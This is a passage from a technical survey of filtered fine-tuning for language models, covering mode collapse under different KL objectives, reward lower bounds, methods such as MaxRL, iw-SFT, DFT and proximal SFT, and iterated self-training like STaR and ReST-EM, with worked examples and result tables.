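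The experiment did not test plain filtered fine-tuning. The closest method it tested, α-DPG at α = 0, has the same target and the same direction of KL. But α-DPG draws samples from the policy as it improves, so more of them pass, and it does not reuse a fixed pool that the model could overfit. It also caps the scores and takes gradient steps on failing samples. So the 61.8% and 88.0% are not estimates of what filtered fine-tuning would achieve.

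Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model, and leave code generation and larger models to future work. Dymetman co-wrote both papers and says this work partly motivated his own, so his theory and the Lean results do not independently confirm each other.

### Other explanations for lost diversity

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered distribution is a sound target and that the divergence used to approach it causes the loss of diversity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the target instead. When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Two passing answers have equal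 rewards, so if one is a thousand times rarer than the other in the base model, it remains so in the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives. With the right adjustment, every passing response has the same probability under the new target. In the five-response example, once the failures are excluded, each of the three passing responses would have a probability of one third. They report that this method improved diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss of quality.

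This is a good reason to want a different target, but it can't explain why a trained model would solve fewer problems than its base model. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution's pass rate is at least as high as the base model's on every prompt, so its pass@k is also at least as high for every k. When a trained model's pass@256 drops below the base model's, as with GRPO on the Lean problems, the model has either missed that target or generalised badly to new problems. That GRPO run had no KL penalty, so the tilted distribution was not its target.

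Gradient ascent on expected reward can destroy diversity even when the model can represent every distribution. Suppose each response in the five-response example has its own parameter, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. The parameter of a passing response y then rises at the rate

q(y) × (1 − pass rate).

A response that is already common is reinforced faster, which makes it more common still. Following the exact gradient from the base model gives:

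| Pass rate reached | y1 | y2 | y3 | Ratio of y2 to y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.101 | 0.509 | 0.291 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.781 | 0.170 | 20.4 |

All three responses earn the same reward, but in the limit the policy puts all its probability on y2. Under the filtered fine-tuning loss, the same parameter changes at the rate p*(y) − q(y), which is zero when the policy matches p*. The forward-KL fit therefore has a stopping point that maximizing expected reward lacks. The numbers would differ in a real network, where responses share parameters and the gradients are noisy.

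Others have made related arguments. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, proposes an update that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, and treats a KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes no longer gain an advantage from being common.

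Changing the divergence in the penalty may not be enough to prevent collapse. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five RL recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one with a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence related to KL. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply under all five. They group responses into strategies according to whether training reinforces them together, and prove that neither penalty can prevent the model from concentrating on one strategy when that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. Their method, which prompts for different strategies during training and balances their progress, beat the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points. The theorem concerns penalties added to a reward, so it does not apply directly to a forward-KL fit to p*.

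The same distinction matters for other comparisons of KL directions. In math tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better results from a reverse-KL penalty than from a forward one, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues show that RL with a forward-KL penalty is not the same as fitting a model by minimizing forward KL, and that its target may not cover every good answer.

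Whether extra diversity helps also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions per problem, but hurt on the MATH500 benchmark, while an entropy penalty had the opposite effects. They got better results by rewarding diversity only among correct answers, which improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) independently supports treating correct answers separately. It compares penalties based on entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence with one based on KL(p*, q⁺), the part of the forward KL that measures proportions among passing answers. This last penalty doesn't pull the policy back towards the base model's failures. Across five random seeds and a range of penalty strengths, it gave the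 best trade-off between the probability of a correct answer and the variety of correct answers in 64 samples.

Keeping correct answers diverse is also a separate problem from keeping unrelated abilities. Lambert argues that reverse KL can be better at preserving those abilities, because RL can adjust the responses it samples without disturbing the rest of the model, while fitting outside data with forward KL may take probability from old abilities to cover new ones. This concern is weaker when the model trains on its own filtered samples, because the target is then a reweighted version of what the model already does.

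Kruszewski and colleagues propose separating the effect of the divergence from that of the training path by starting α-DPG at a low α and gradually raising it. If the final model were more diverse than one trained at the high α throughout, the path would matter. If the two were equally diverse, the best fit available at the high α would be the more likely explanation for their diversity. They have not run this experiment, but Dymetman's small model collapsed less when it started from a moderate β, which suggests that the path matters.

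## How filtered fine-tuning relates to maximising reward

Filtered fine-tuning fits the model to p*, the base model's distribution conditioned on passing the filter, but most developers use it to raise the pass rate. A model that matches p* exactly always passes, because every sample from p* does. When the match is imperfect, an old inequality relates the closeness of the fit to the pass rate.

### A lower bound on expected reward

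As before, a(y) is the base model's probability of response y, q(y) is the policy's, and v(y) is 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails.

1. Write the policy's pass rate m as an average over base-model samples:

   m = Σ q(y) v(y) = Σ a(y) v(y) × q(y)/a(y).

2. Any positive number z satisfies z ≥ 1 + log z, with equality only at z = 1. Applying this to the ratio q(y)/a(y) gives

   m ≥ Σ a(y) v(y) [1 + log( q(y)/a(y) )].

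3. Since a(y) v(y) = A1 p*(y), the right-hand side is a constant plus A1 × Σ p*(y) log q(y).

4. That last sum is the filtered fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the pass rate.

The same argument works for any non-negative reward. The result is reward-weighted regression, which multiplies each sample's log-probability by its reward before averaging. With rewards of 0 and 1, this weighting is the same as filtering. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, credit reward-weighted regression to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007). They take the general form of the bound from Le Roux (2016), who derived reward-weighted regression from it. Their paper applies the bound to curated data for language models.

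In terms of KL divergence, the bound is

A1 × (1 − log A1 − KL(p*, q)).

Before training, KL(p*, q) equals −log A1, so the bound equals A1, the base model's pass rate. As training proceeds, the bound becomes A1 × (1 + the reduction in loss since the start). Any reduction therefore guarantees a pass rate above the base model's, even if the model cannot represent p*. The guaranteed improvement may be small. In Dymetman's bigram experiment, the base model passed about 35% of the time, and the best forward-KL fit had a divergence of 1.02. The bound guarantees that this fit passes at least about 36% of the time, and it actually passed about 39%. The loss in the bound is averaged over every passing output the base model could produce, so a model that memorises its training samples can have a very low training loss without any such guarantee.

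The table shows the bound for the five-response example. Policies A and B come from Dymetman's comparison. A keeps nearly the right proportions among passing answers, while B almost always outputs y3.

| Model | True pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filtered distribution p* | 1 | 0.85 |
| Policy A | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Always y2 | 1 | minus infinity |

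### Whether the gap is a defect

Qin and Springenberg treat the gap between the bound and the true pass rate as a weakness of SFT, and point out that the gap grows as the policy moves away from the model that produced the data. They are right if only reward matters. A model that always answers y2 earns the maximum reward but gets the worst possible value of the bound, and policy B also scores well below policy A on the bound.

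But the gap also makes the fit keep every passing response. The bound falls to minus infinity for "always y2" because that model gives y1 and y3 zero probability. Without a gap, the objective would be expected reward itself, which is the same for "always y2" and p*.

A tighter bound helps separate the two issues. The previous section gave the identity KL(p*, q) = −log m + KL(p*, q⁺), where q⁺ is the policy conditioned on passing. Since the last term is never negative,

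m ≥ exp(−KL(p*, q)).

For the five models in the table, this gives 0.50, 1, 0.93, 0.40 and 0. The gap at p* has disappeared, so the first bound's shortfall of 0.15 came only from using 1 + log z. That shortfall is larger on hard prompts. With a base pass rate of 0.01, the first bound never exceeds 0.056, although p* always passes.

On a log scale, the remaining gap is exactly KL(p*, q⁺), the error in the proportions of passing answers. Calling this gap a defect implies that the base model's proportions are not worth keeping, as Korbak's critics argue. Both bounds depend on the policy only through KL(p*, q), so they have the same best policy, and tightening the first into the second does not change training.

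### The policy gradient on fresh samples

At the base model, the lower bound equals the true pass rate and has the same slope. The first step of filtered fine-tuning is therefore a policy-gradient step. Since ∇q(y) = q(y) ∇log q(y), the gradient of the pass rate is

∇m = Σ q(y) v(y) ∇log q(y).

SFT on accepted samples averages ∇log q(y) over the responses that pass. These make up a fraction m of all the samples, so their average is

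∇m / m = ∇log m.

For a single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction. With several prompts, the direction of the update depends on how the developer weights them. Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 0.8 and 0.02. If the developer pools all accepted samples, the first prompt gets 40 times the weight of the second, and the average update follows the gradient of the mean pass rate. If each prompt counts equally, the update follows the gradient of the mean log pass rate.

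These objectives weight improvements differently. Raising a pass rate from 0.80 to 0.82 increases the mean pass rate as much as raising it from 0.02 to 0.04. On the log scale, the second improvement is 28 times as large as the first.

The equivalence holds only while the samples come from the current policy. If a developer keeps training on a stored set, the samples still represent the old policy, so the fit stops at p* and the proportions are preserved. If the developer draws fresh samples at every step, there is no such stopping point, and the logarithm doesn't preserve the proportions. In the softmax calculation of the previous section, switching from m to log m only divides each update by m, so the policy follows the same path towards "always y2" at a different speed.

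### Other transforms of the pass rate

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, extend this analysis by showing that several popular algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards perform gradient ascent on the average of h(m), where h is some increasing function. The slope of h sets the weight on each prompt's ∇m.

| Method | h(m) | m = 0.02 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.98 |
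|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or filtering with pooled samples | m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √m | 7.1 | 2 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Filtering with equal weight per prompt | log m | 50 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| GRPO dividing by the variance | log( m/(1 − m) ) | 51 | 4 | 6.25 | 51 |

The arcsine for GRPO comes from its division by the standard deviation of the rewards. These entries assume many samples per prompt. With only N samples, some prompts produce no passing response and drop out of the update. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on self-play training, shows that this multiplies the average update for log m by 1 − (1 − m)^N, where m is the prompt's pass rate. With eight samples, this factor is 0.15 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 and almost 1 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8. The "equal weight per prompt" therefore becomes a weighting of nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the easy prompt.

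Davis and Recht describe how to avoid this by sampling until a fixed number of responses pass. The average update is then exactly ∇log m, but each accepted response to the hard prompt takes 50 draws on average.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to m itself. With one question, every increasing h ranks models identically. With many questions and a model that can answer them all, every h has the same optimum, a pass rate of 1 everywhere. Between these cases, the choice of h affects the speed of training and which questions a limited model fails to learn, and they consider those effects hard to predict. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to one over two standard classifier losses, neither of which is best for every task.

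They also say that log m is not generally a maximum-likelihood objective. Ordinary maximum likelihood raises the probability of one recorded answer, whereas maximising log m raises the combined probability of every answer that passes. The two are the same only if a question has a single correct answer.

### Training on the log pass rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that log m is the principled objective and expected reward is a substitute. It treats a model's reasoning as a hidden step and only the final answer as the output, so the pass rate is the probability of the correct answer, and ordinary classifier training would maximise its logarithm. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, this satisfies Davis and Recht's condition. The argument is weaker for programs and proofs, where many different outputs can pass.

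The paper's method, MaxRL, adds up the gradients of the passing samples and divides by the number that passed. REINFORCE divides by the number drawn. With N samples per prompt, the average MaxRL update is exactly the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@N/N.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − m)^(k−1) ∇m. Dividing this by k and summing over k from 1 to N gives [1 + (1 − m) + (1 − m)² + …] ∇m, which approaches ∇m/m, the gradient of log m, as N grows. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Extra samples make a REINFORCE update less noisy, and in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log m.

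The final version also subtracts the average gradient over all samples to reduce noise. Its code is then almost identical to GRPO's, except that it divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one response in eight passes, that response gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

The researchers tested MaxRL in four settings:

- **Image classification.** They trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, where exact maximum likelihood is just the usual classification loss. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked it. REINFORCE made little progress because it started with a very low pass rate.
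- **Mazes.** They trained a small transformer on a million generated mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.
- **School mathematics.** They trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 passes over the GSM8K dataset. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-sample accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and was the only method whose pass@k was consistently above the base model's.
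- **Competition mathematics.** They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and evaluated each on four benchmarks. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in 7 of the 8 cases.

For a single prompt, maximising log m follows the same path as maximising m, so the improvement in pass@k probably comes from how MaxRL balances prompts. The measurements fit this explanation. GRPO and RLOO pushed most prompts towards a pass rate of 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad spread and found at least one correct answer for more of the training prompts. Every method compared drew new samples from the current policy, and MaxRL's baseline also uses failed samples. The results therefore support weighting prompts equally, but they don't measure the performance of fine-tuning on a stored, filtered dataset.

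The logarithm can also matter when success rates are about the same. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability a model gives to a reference answer with rewards based on the logarithm of that probability. Both produced similar accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, but models trained on success rate or raw probability had very poor perplexity, a measure of how much probability a model gives to the correct text. Raising a correct answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the success rate but changes the log-probability enormously. The models trained on log-probability were therefore less confident in their wrong answers.

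### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg keep the stored samples and try to close the gap in the lower bound with importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT).

1. Start with accepted samples from a reference model a. Choose another distribution s, and rewrite the pass rate as m = Σ a(y) v(y) × s(y)/a(y) × q(y)/s(y).
2. Apply z ≥ 1 + log z to q(y)/s(y) instead of q(y)/a(y). The new bound equals the true pass rate if s and q are the same.
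3. Set s to a recent copy of the policy, and train by maximising the average of (s(y)/a(y)) × log q(y) over the accepted samples.
4. Update s from time to time as the policy changes.

The weight s(y)/a(y) is large for responses that training has already made more likely. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always does, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. Two thirds of the rewarded pulls are on the right, so plain filtered SFT learns to pull right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. With the weights and an exact fit, each update of s doubles the odds of pulling right, from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1, so the policy approaches the optimum of always pulling right.

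In the five-response example, iw-SFT does not correct drift among the passing answers, as plain filtered fine-tuning does. Suppose training has drifted to policy B, which almost always answers y3. A plain filtered fit would restore the probabilities of the passing answers to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. If s is policy B, an exact iw-SFT fit gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. It removes the failures but leaves the drift, because a bound without a gap is the same whichever passing answers the policy gives. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that their policy collapses onto one action in the lever example, where that action happens to be the right one.

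The weights are also hard to use in practice. Each response's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can be extremely large or small for a long response. Qin and Springenberg limit it by clipping or smoothing the per-token terms, but their description leaves the exact weights unclear. They give a clipping range of 0.2 to 1.8, which makes sense for a ratio, since an unchanged token has a ratio of 1. But their algorithm clips the ratio's logarithm, which is 0 for an unchanged token and so falls outside that range.

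In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 curated reasoning examples and compared its results with published results for plain SFT on the same data. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Plain SFT | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
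| Plain SFT, with forced longer reasoning | 56.7% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3% | 95.2% | 60.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |
| R1 distillation, 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain over plain SFT is three problems, and the table does not show the spread across training runs. The experiment also departs from the theory, because the derivation requires the weights to measure the distance from the distribution that produced the data, and they did not. A different model had written the examples, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they used the starting model in place of the reference.

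They also tested the method on simulated robots, where each recorded attempt has a score. On a walking task with data of mixed quality, plain SFT scored 58.8. Sampling better attempts more often raised this to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. The best RL baseline scored 81.8. With expert data, the three versions of SFT performed about equally well.

### Reweighting individual tokens

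Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, also start from the similarity between SFT and RL but change the loss differently. They write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient that rewards only exact copies of the training response and multiplies this reward by 1/q(y). They argue that the 1/q(y) factor makes training unstable when the model gives a response low probability. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

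Since q ∇log q = ∇q, DFT maximises the probabilities of the training tokens, whereas SFT maximises their logarithms. Wu and colleagues thus make the opposite choice for tokens from the one MaxRL makes for prompts, where it uses log m rather than m. DFT raises the probability of rare tokens much more weakly than SFT does. If a training token has a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes its score before the softmax upwards with a strength of 0.99, and DFT with a strength of 0.0099.

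DFT also changes which policy is optimal. If each response in the five-response example were a single token, DFT would maximise Σ p*(y) q(y). The optimal policy would then always answer y2, because y2 is the most common passing response. DFT's objective therefore favours collapse even on a fixed dataset, where the ordinary filtered loss would preserve p*.

One of their experiments compares DFT with filtered fine-tuning. They sampled four responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 100,000 mathematics questions and kept about 140,000 that were correct. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

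| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.92% |
| DPO | 23.20% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 23.97% |
| PPO | 28.66% |
| GRPO | 32.00% |
| DFT on the filtered samples | 35.43% |

The 11-point gain over ordinary filtered fine-tuning is large, but the theory may not explain it. The derivation calls for weighting each response by its full probability. When Wu and colleagues did this on NuminaMath-CoT, a dataset of worked mathematics solutions, the model scored 15.75%, no better than without training. Weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.58%. Their tests used a chat template and a sampling temperature of 1. The same untrained model averaged 33.1% when Liu and colleagues gave it the question without a template. The test settings differ, but some of DFT's gain may come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer responses also makes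 fewer random errors at temperature 1, which could raise its average score without enabling it to solve new problems.

DFT does worse than SFT when the model has to learn answers to which it initially assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions.

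Proximal SFT instead limits how far each token's probability can move. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the clipping rule from PPO and give every training token an advantage of 1. Training stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.28 times its value under a recent copy of the model. A token that starts at 0.10 can therefore rise only to about 0.128 until the copy is updated. Clipping doesn't tighten the lower bound, and Zhu and colleagues describe it mainly as a regulariser.

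They trained two models on long mathematical solutions, then ran RL on the results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 52.7 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 59.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.4 | 59.9 | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Proximal SFT, then RL | 53.3 | 64.1 | 41.8 | 62.0 |

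Proximal SFT was about a point worse than SFT at mathematics before RL and about a point better after it. Its main advantage was on other tasks, and much of that came from one instruction-following benchmark. On that benchmark, SFT cut Llama's score from 78.1 to 33.5, while Proximal SFT cut it only to 69.8. Without it, Proximal SFT's lead on other tasks before RL falls from 3.4 points to 0.8 for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama.

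## What happens when filtering and fine-tuning are repeated

RAFT repeats its loop until the reward stops rising, using the model from each round to generate samples for the next. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, gives a guarantee for the whole sequence of rounds. This guarantee is weaker than it looks and doesn't explain most of what later rounds achieve in practice.

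### The loop as expectation-maximisation

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of filtered fine-tuning called ReST-EM. The derivation treats the verifier's pass as the observed data and the response as a hidden variable, as if we knew that a response had passed but not which one.

Let q be the current policy, m its pass rate and q⁺ the policy conditioned on passing. For any distribution s that gives failing responses zero probability,

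log m = −KL(s, q) + KL(s, q⁺).

The last term is never negative, so −KL(s, q) is a lower bound on the log pass rate. EM raises the bound in two steps.

1. **Expectation step.** Hold the policy fixed and choose the s that closes the gap, which is s = q⁺. Sampling from the policy and discarding failures draws from exactly this distribution.
2. **Maximisation step.** Hold s fixed and choose a new policy q′ that minimises KL(s, q′). This is SFT on the accepted samples.

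If m′ is the new pass rate, then

log m′ ≥ −KL(s, q′) ≥ −KL(s, q) = log m.

The log pass rate therefore cannot fall after an exact round, even if the model cannot represent the filtered distribution. With several prompts of equal weight, this guarantee applies to the average log pass rate, so the pass rate on an individual prompt can still fall. If the developer instead pools all accepted samples, the mean pass rate cannot fall.

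Even when the pass rate cannot fall, it may not rise. In the uniform version of Dymetman's three-token problem, the best bigram fit passes no more often than the base model, so the pass rate stays at one third however many times the loop is repeated.

Real training also breaks the conditions in several ways:

- **Partial optimisation.** The argument only needs q′ to have a lower loss on s than q had. Training that continues from the current model can meet this condition without finishing the job. ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round, so if training stops early, the new model may fit the accepted samples worse than the old one did.
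- **Few samples.** As with the earlier bound on reward, the guarantee does not cover a model that merely memorises its stored samples.
- **Prompts with no accepted sample.** These drop out of the loss, so nothing prevents their pass rates from falling. With 32 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 1% yields no passing response 72% of the time.
- **Altered sampling.** Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and from only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so their accepted samples did not follow q⁺ exactly.

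### Where exact repetition leads

Suppose a developer accepts each response y with probability w(y), and training fits the accepted samples perfectly. Each round multiplies the distribution by w and renormalises it, so after k rounds

q(y) = a(y) w(y)^k / Z,

where a(y) is the base model's probability and Z makes the total 1. With a verifier, w is 0 or 1 and w^k equals w. The first round reaches the filtered distribution p*, and the second changes nothing because every sample already passes.

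Repeated filtering with graded weights has no such stopping point. Suppose the developer in the five-response example discards all failures, always keeps y1, and keeps y2 and y3 80% of the time because they are a little long.

| Rounds | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.419 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.433 | 0.312 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.956 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Over repeated rounds, even a mild preference in the filter almost entirely determines what the model produces. Best-of-n compounds even faster. One round of best-of-4 raises the cumulative distribution of rewards to the fourth power, and a second round raises the result to the fourth power again. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution exactly each time, three rounds are equivalent to a single round of best-of-64 but use 12 samples per prompt instead of 64.

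*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a softer selection rule. Users of an image generator see K images and pick one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model trains on the chosen images. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies the model's distribution by exp(reward). After t rounds the result is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t, so the number of rounds takes the place of the KL penalty.

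For finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of exp(reward) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Progress therefore slows as the outputs become equally good. The model converges to the initial distribution restricted to outputs with the highest reward, which for a pass-or-fail reward is p* again. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and fits the filtered distribution exactly in each round.

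### Why later rounds can still help

If one exact round is enough, developers' gains from a second round must come from something the calculation leaves out. The first round of training may have left some failures for the second to remove. Training on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others, which probably matters more.

The earlier model reasons carefully on 30% of attempts and guesses on 70%, with pass rates of 90% and 20%. Suppose training teaches it how often to use each approach, but not the answers to particular questions. On fresh questions, the filter then weights each approach by its pass rate, so each round multiplies the odds of careful reasoning by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

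| Rounds | Share of careful attempts | Pass rate on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The gains are 25, 17 and 5 points, and the pass rate can never exceed 0.90, because the filter only selects among approaches the model already has. The example is invented, but gains often shrink like this when filtering is repeated. The example also suggests why a stricter filter might help for more rounds. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that checking every reasoning step, which rejects lucky guesses, kept accuracy rising across rounds.

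### STaR and ReST-EM

The Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential version of the loop for language models. The researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples. For each training question, the model wrote one rationale (its intermediate reasoning) and an answer. The researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the new model to generate the next set.

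They noticed that the model stops improving when it stops solving new training problems, because failed attempts provide no training signal. To fix this, they give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write a rationale that leads to that answer, a method they call rationalization. They leave the hint out of the training example.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
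| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. The researchers ran the loop until performance levelled off. On the GSM8K word problems, this took 36 rounds without hints and 10 more with them. Even by the end, the version without hints had used rationales from only about a quarter of the training problems.

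The transfer between prompts is clearest in addition. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on n-digit sums until it did well on (n−1)-digit sums. Each round of training let it solve the next length often enough for some correct samples to pass the filter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales.

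Zelikman and colleagues tried using more sampling instead of hints, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but this consistently produced worse models because more of the correct answers came with wrong reasoning. The loop also requires a model that already has some reasoning ability, and GPT-2 could not bootstrap itself even on arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues dropped the hints and drew more samples. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, they drew 32 samples per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, kept at most 10 correct ones per problem, and fine-tuned the base model on them. With 32 samples, a problem with a 90% pass rate would have nine times the weight of one with a 10% pass rate if there were no cap, and the cap reduces this to about three times.

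The larger model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Rounds after the first improved performance only slightly on MATH and reduced it on APPS, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both cases. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is consistent with APPS having the smaller training set.

They also tested whether repetition itself helps or only the extra data does. A single round on MATH with three times as many samples from the base model reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, which slightly favours repetition. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, and they lacked the resources to repeat runs to measure the noise.

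Restarting from the base model each round, instead of continuing from the previous round's model, made little difference on APPS but gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested. By contrast, GRPO without a KL penalty had a lower pass@k than its base model at high k on the Lean proofs. The PaLM 2-L result suggests that a few rounds of filtered fine-tuning need not reduce coverage, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

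Results from 2026 mostly show the same slowdown. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a STaR-style experiment with a free verifier and four independent training runs. Between the first and second rounds, the average gain in pass@8 fell from 7.2 points to 1.9 on easy problems and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones. The gains shrank in all four runs. The paper attributes the slowdown on easy problems to a lack of further problems within the base model's reach, and finds no sign that the model itself degraded.

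*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) gives a small counterexample, in which a model was trained to repair structured workflows. The model could initially solve 10 of 32 test cases within 32 attempts. Training on 16 accepted outputs raised this to 13, and adding 14 more, generated by the improved model, raised it to 22. With so few examples, this shows only that a second round can improve a model more than the first.

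### Sampling rationales with the answer known

Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, make the rationale the hidden variable and the correct answer the observed one. The expectation step then needs rationales drawn from the model's own distribution given both question and answer. They compare three ways of getting them:

- **Rejection sampling** draws a rationale and answer from the question alone and keeps them if the answer is correct.
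- **STaR** does the same, but after a failure it tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
- **Prompt posterior sampling** gives the hint on every attempt.

All three methods discard attempts that end in the wrong answer. The experiments tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on predicting the scores that people had given to texts. In HelpSteer2, people rated responses on five qualities using a five-point scale, and in Summarize from Feedback, they rated summaries on four qualities using a seven-point scale. Each run used 2,000 training examples, 2,000 test examples and five rounds. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over all models and qualities.

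| Method | HelpSteer2 | Summarize from Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% | 13.2% |
| Rejection sampling, one attempt | 34.4% | 18.0% |
| STaR | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Prompt posterior sampling | 51.7% | 45.2% |

Prompt posterior sampling had the highest score in 37 of the 45 combinations of model and quality, often with fewer training examples than STaR. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that its rationales were better. In the setting they examine most closely, accuracy under both methods rose over the rounds and then levelled off.

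This ranking fits the EM account poorly. Rejection sampling is the only one of the three methods that draws from the distribution the expectation step requires, and it did worst. A hint changes which rationales the model writes, and checking the answer afterwards doesn't undo that change, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the two better methods. Allowing three or five attempts instead of one sometimes helped rejection sampling, but it still did much worse.

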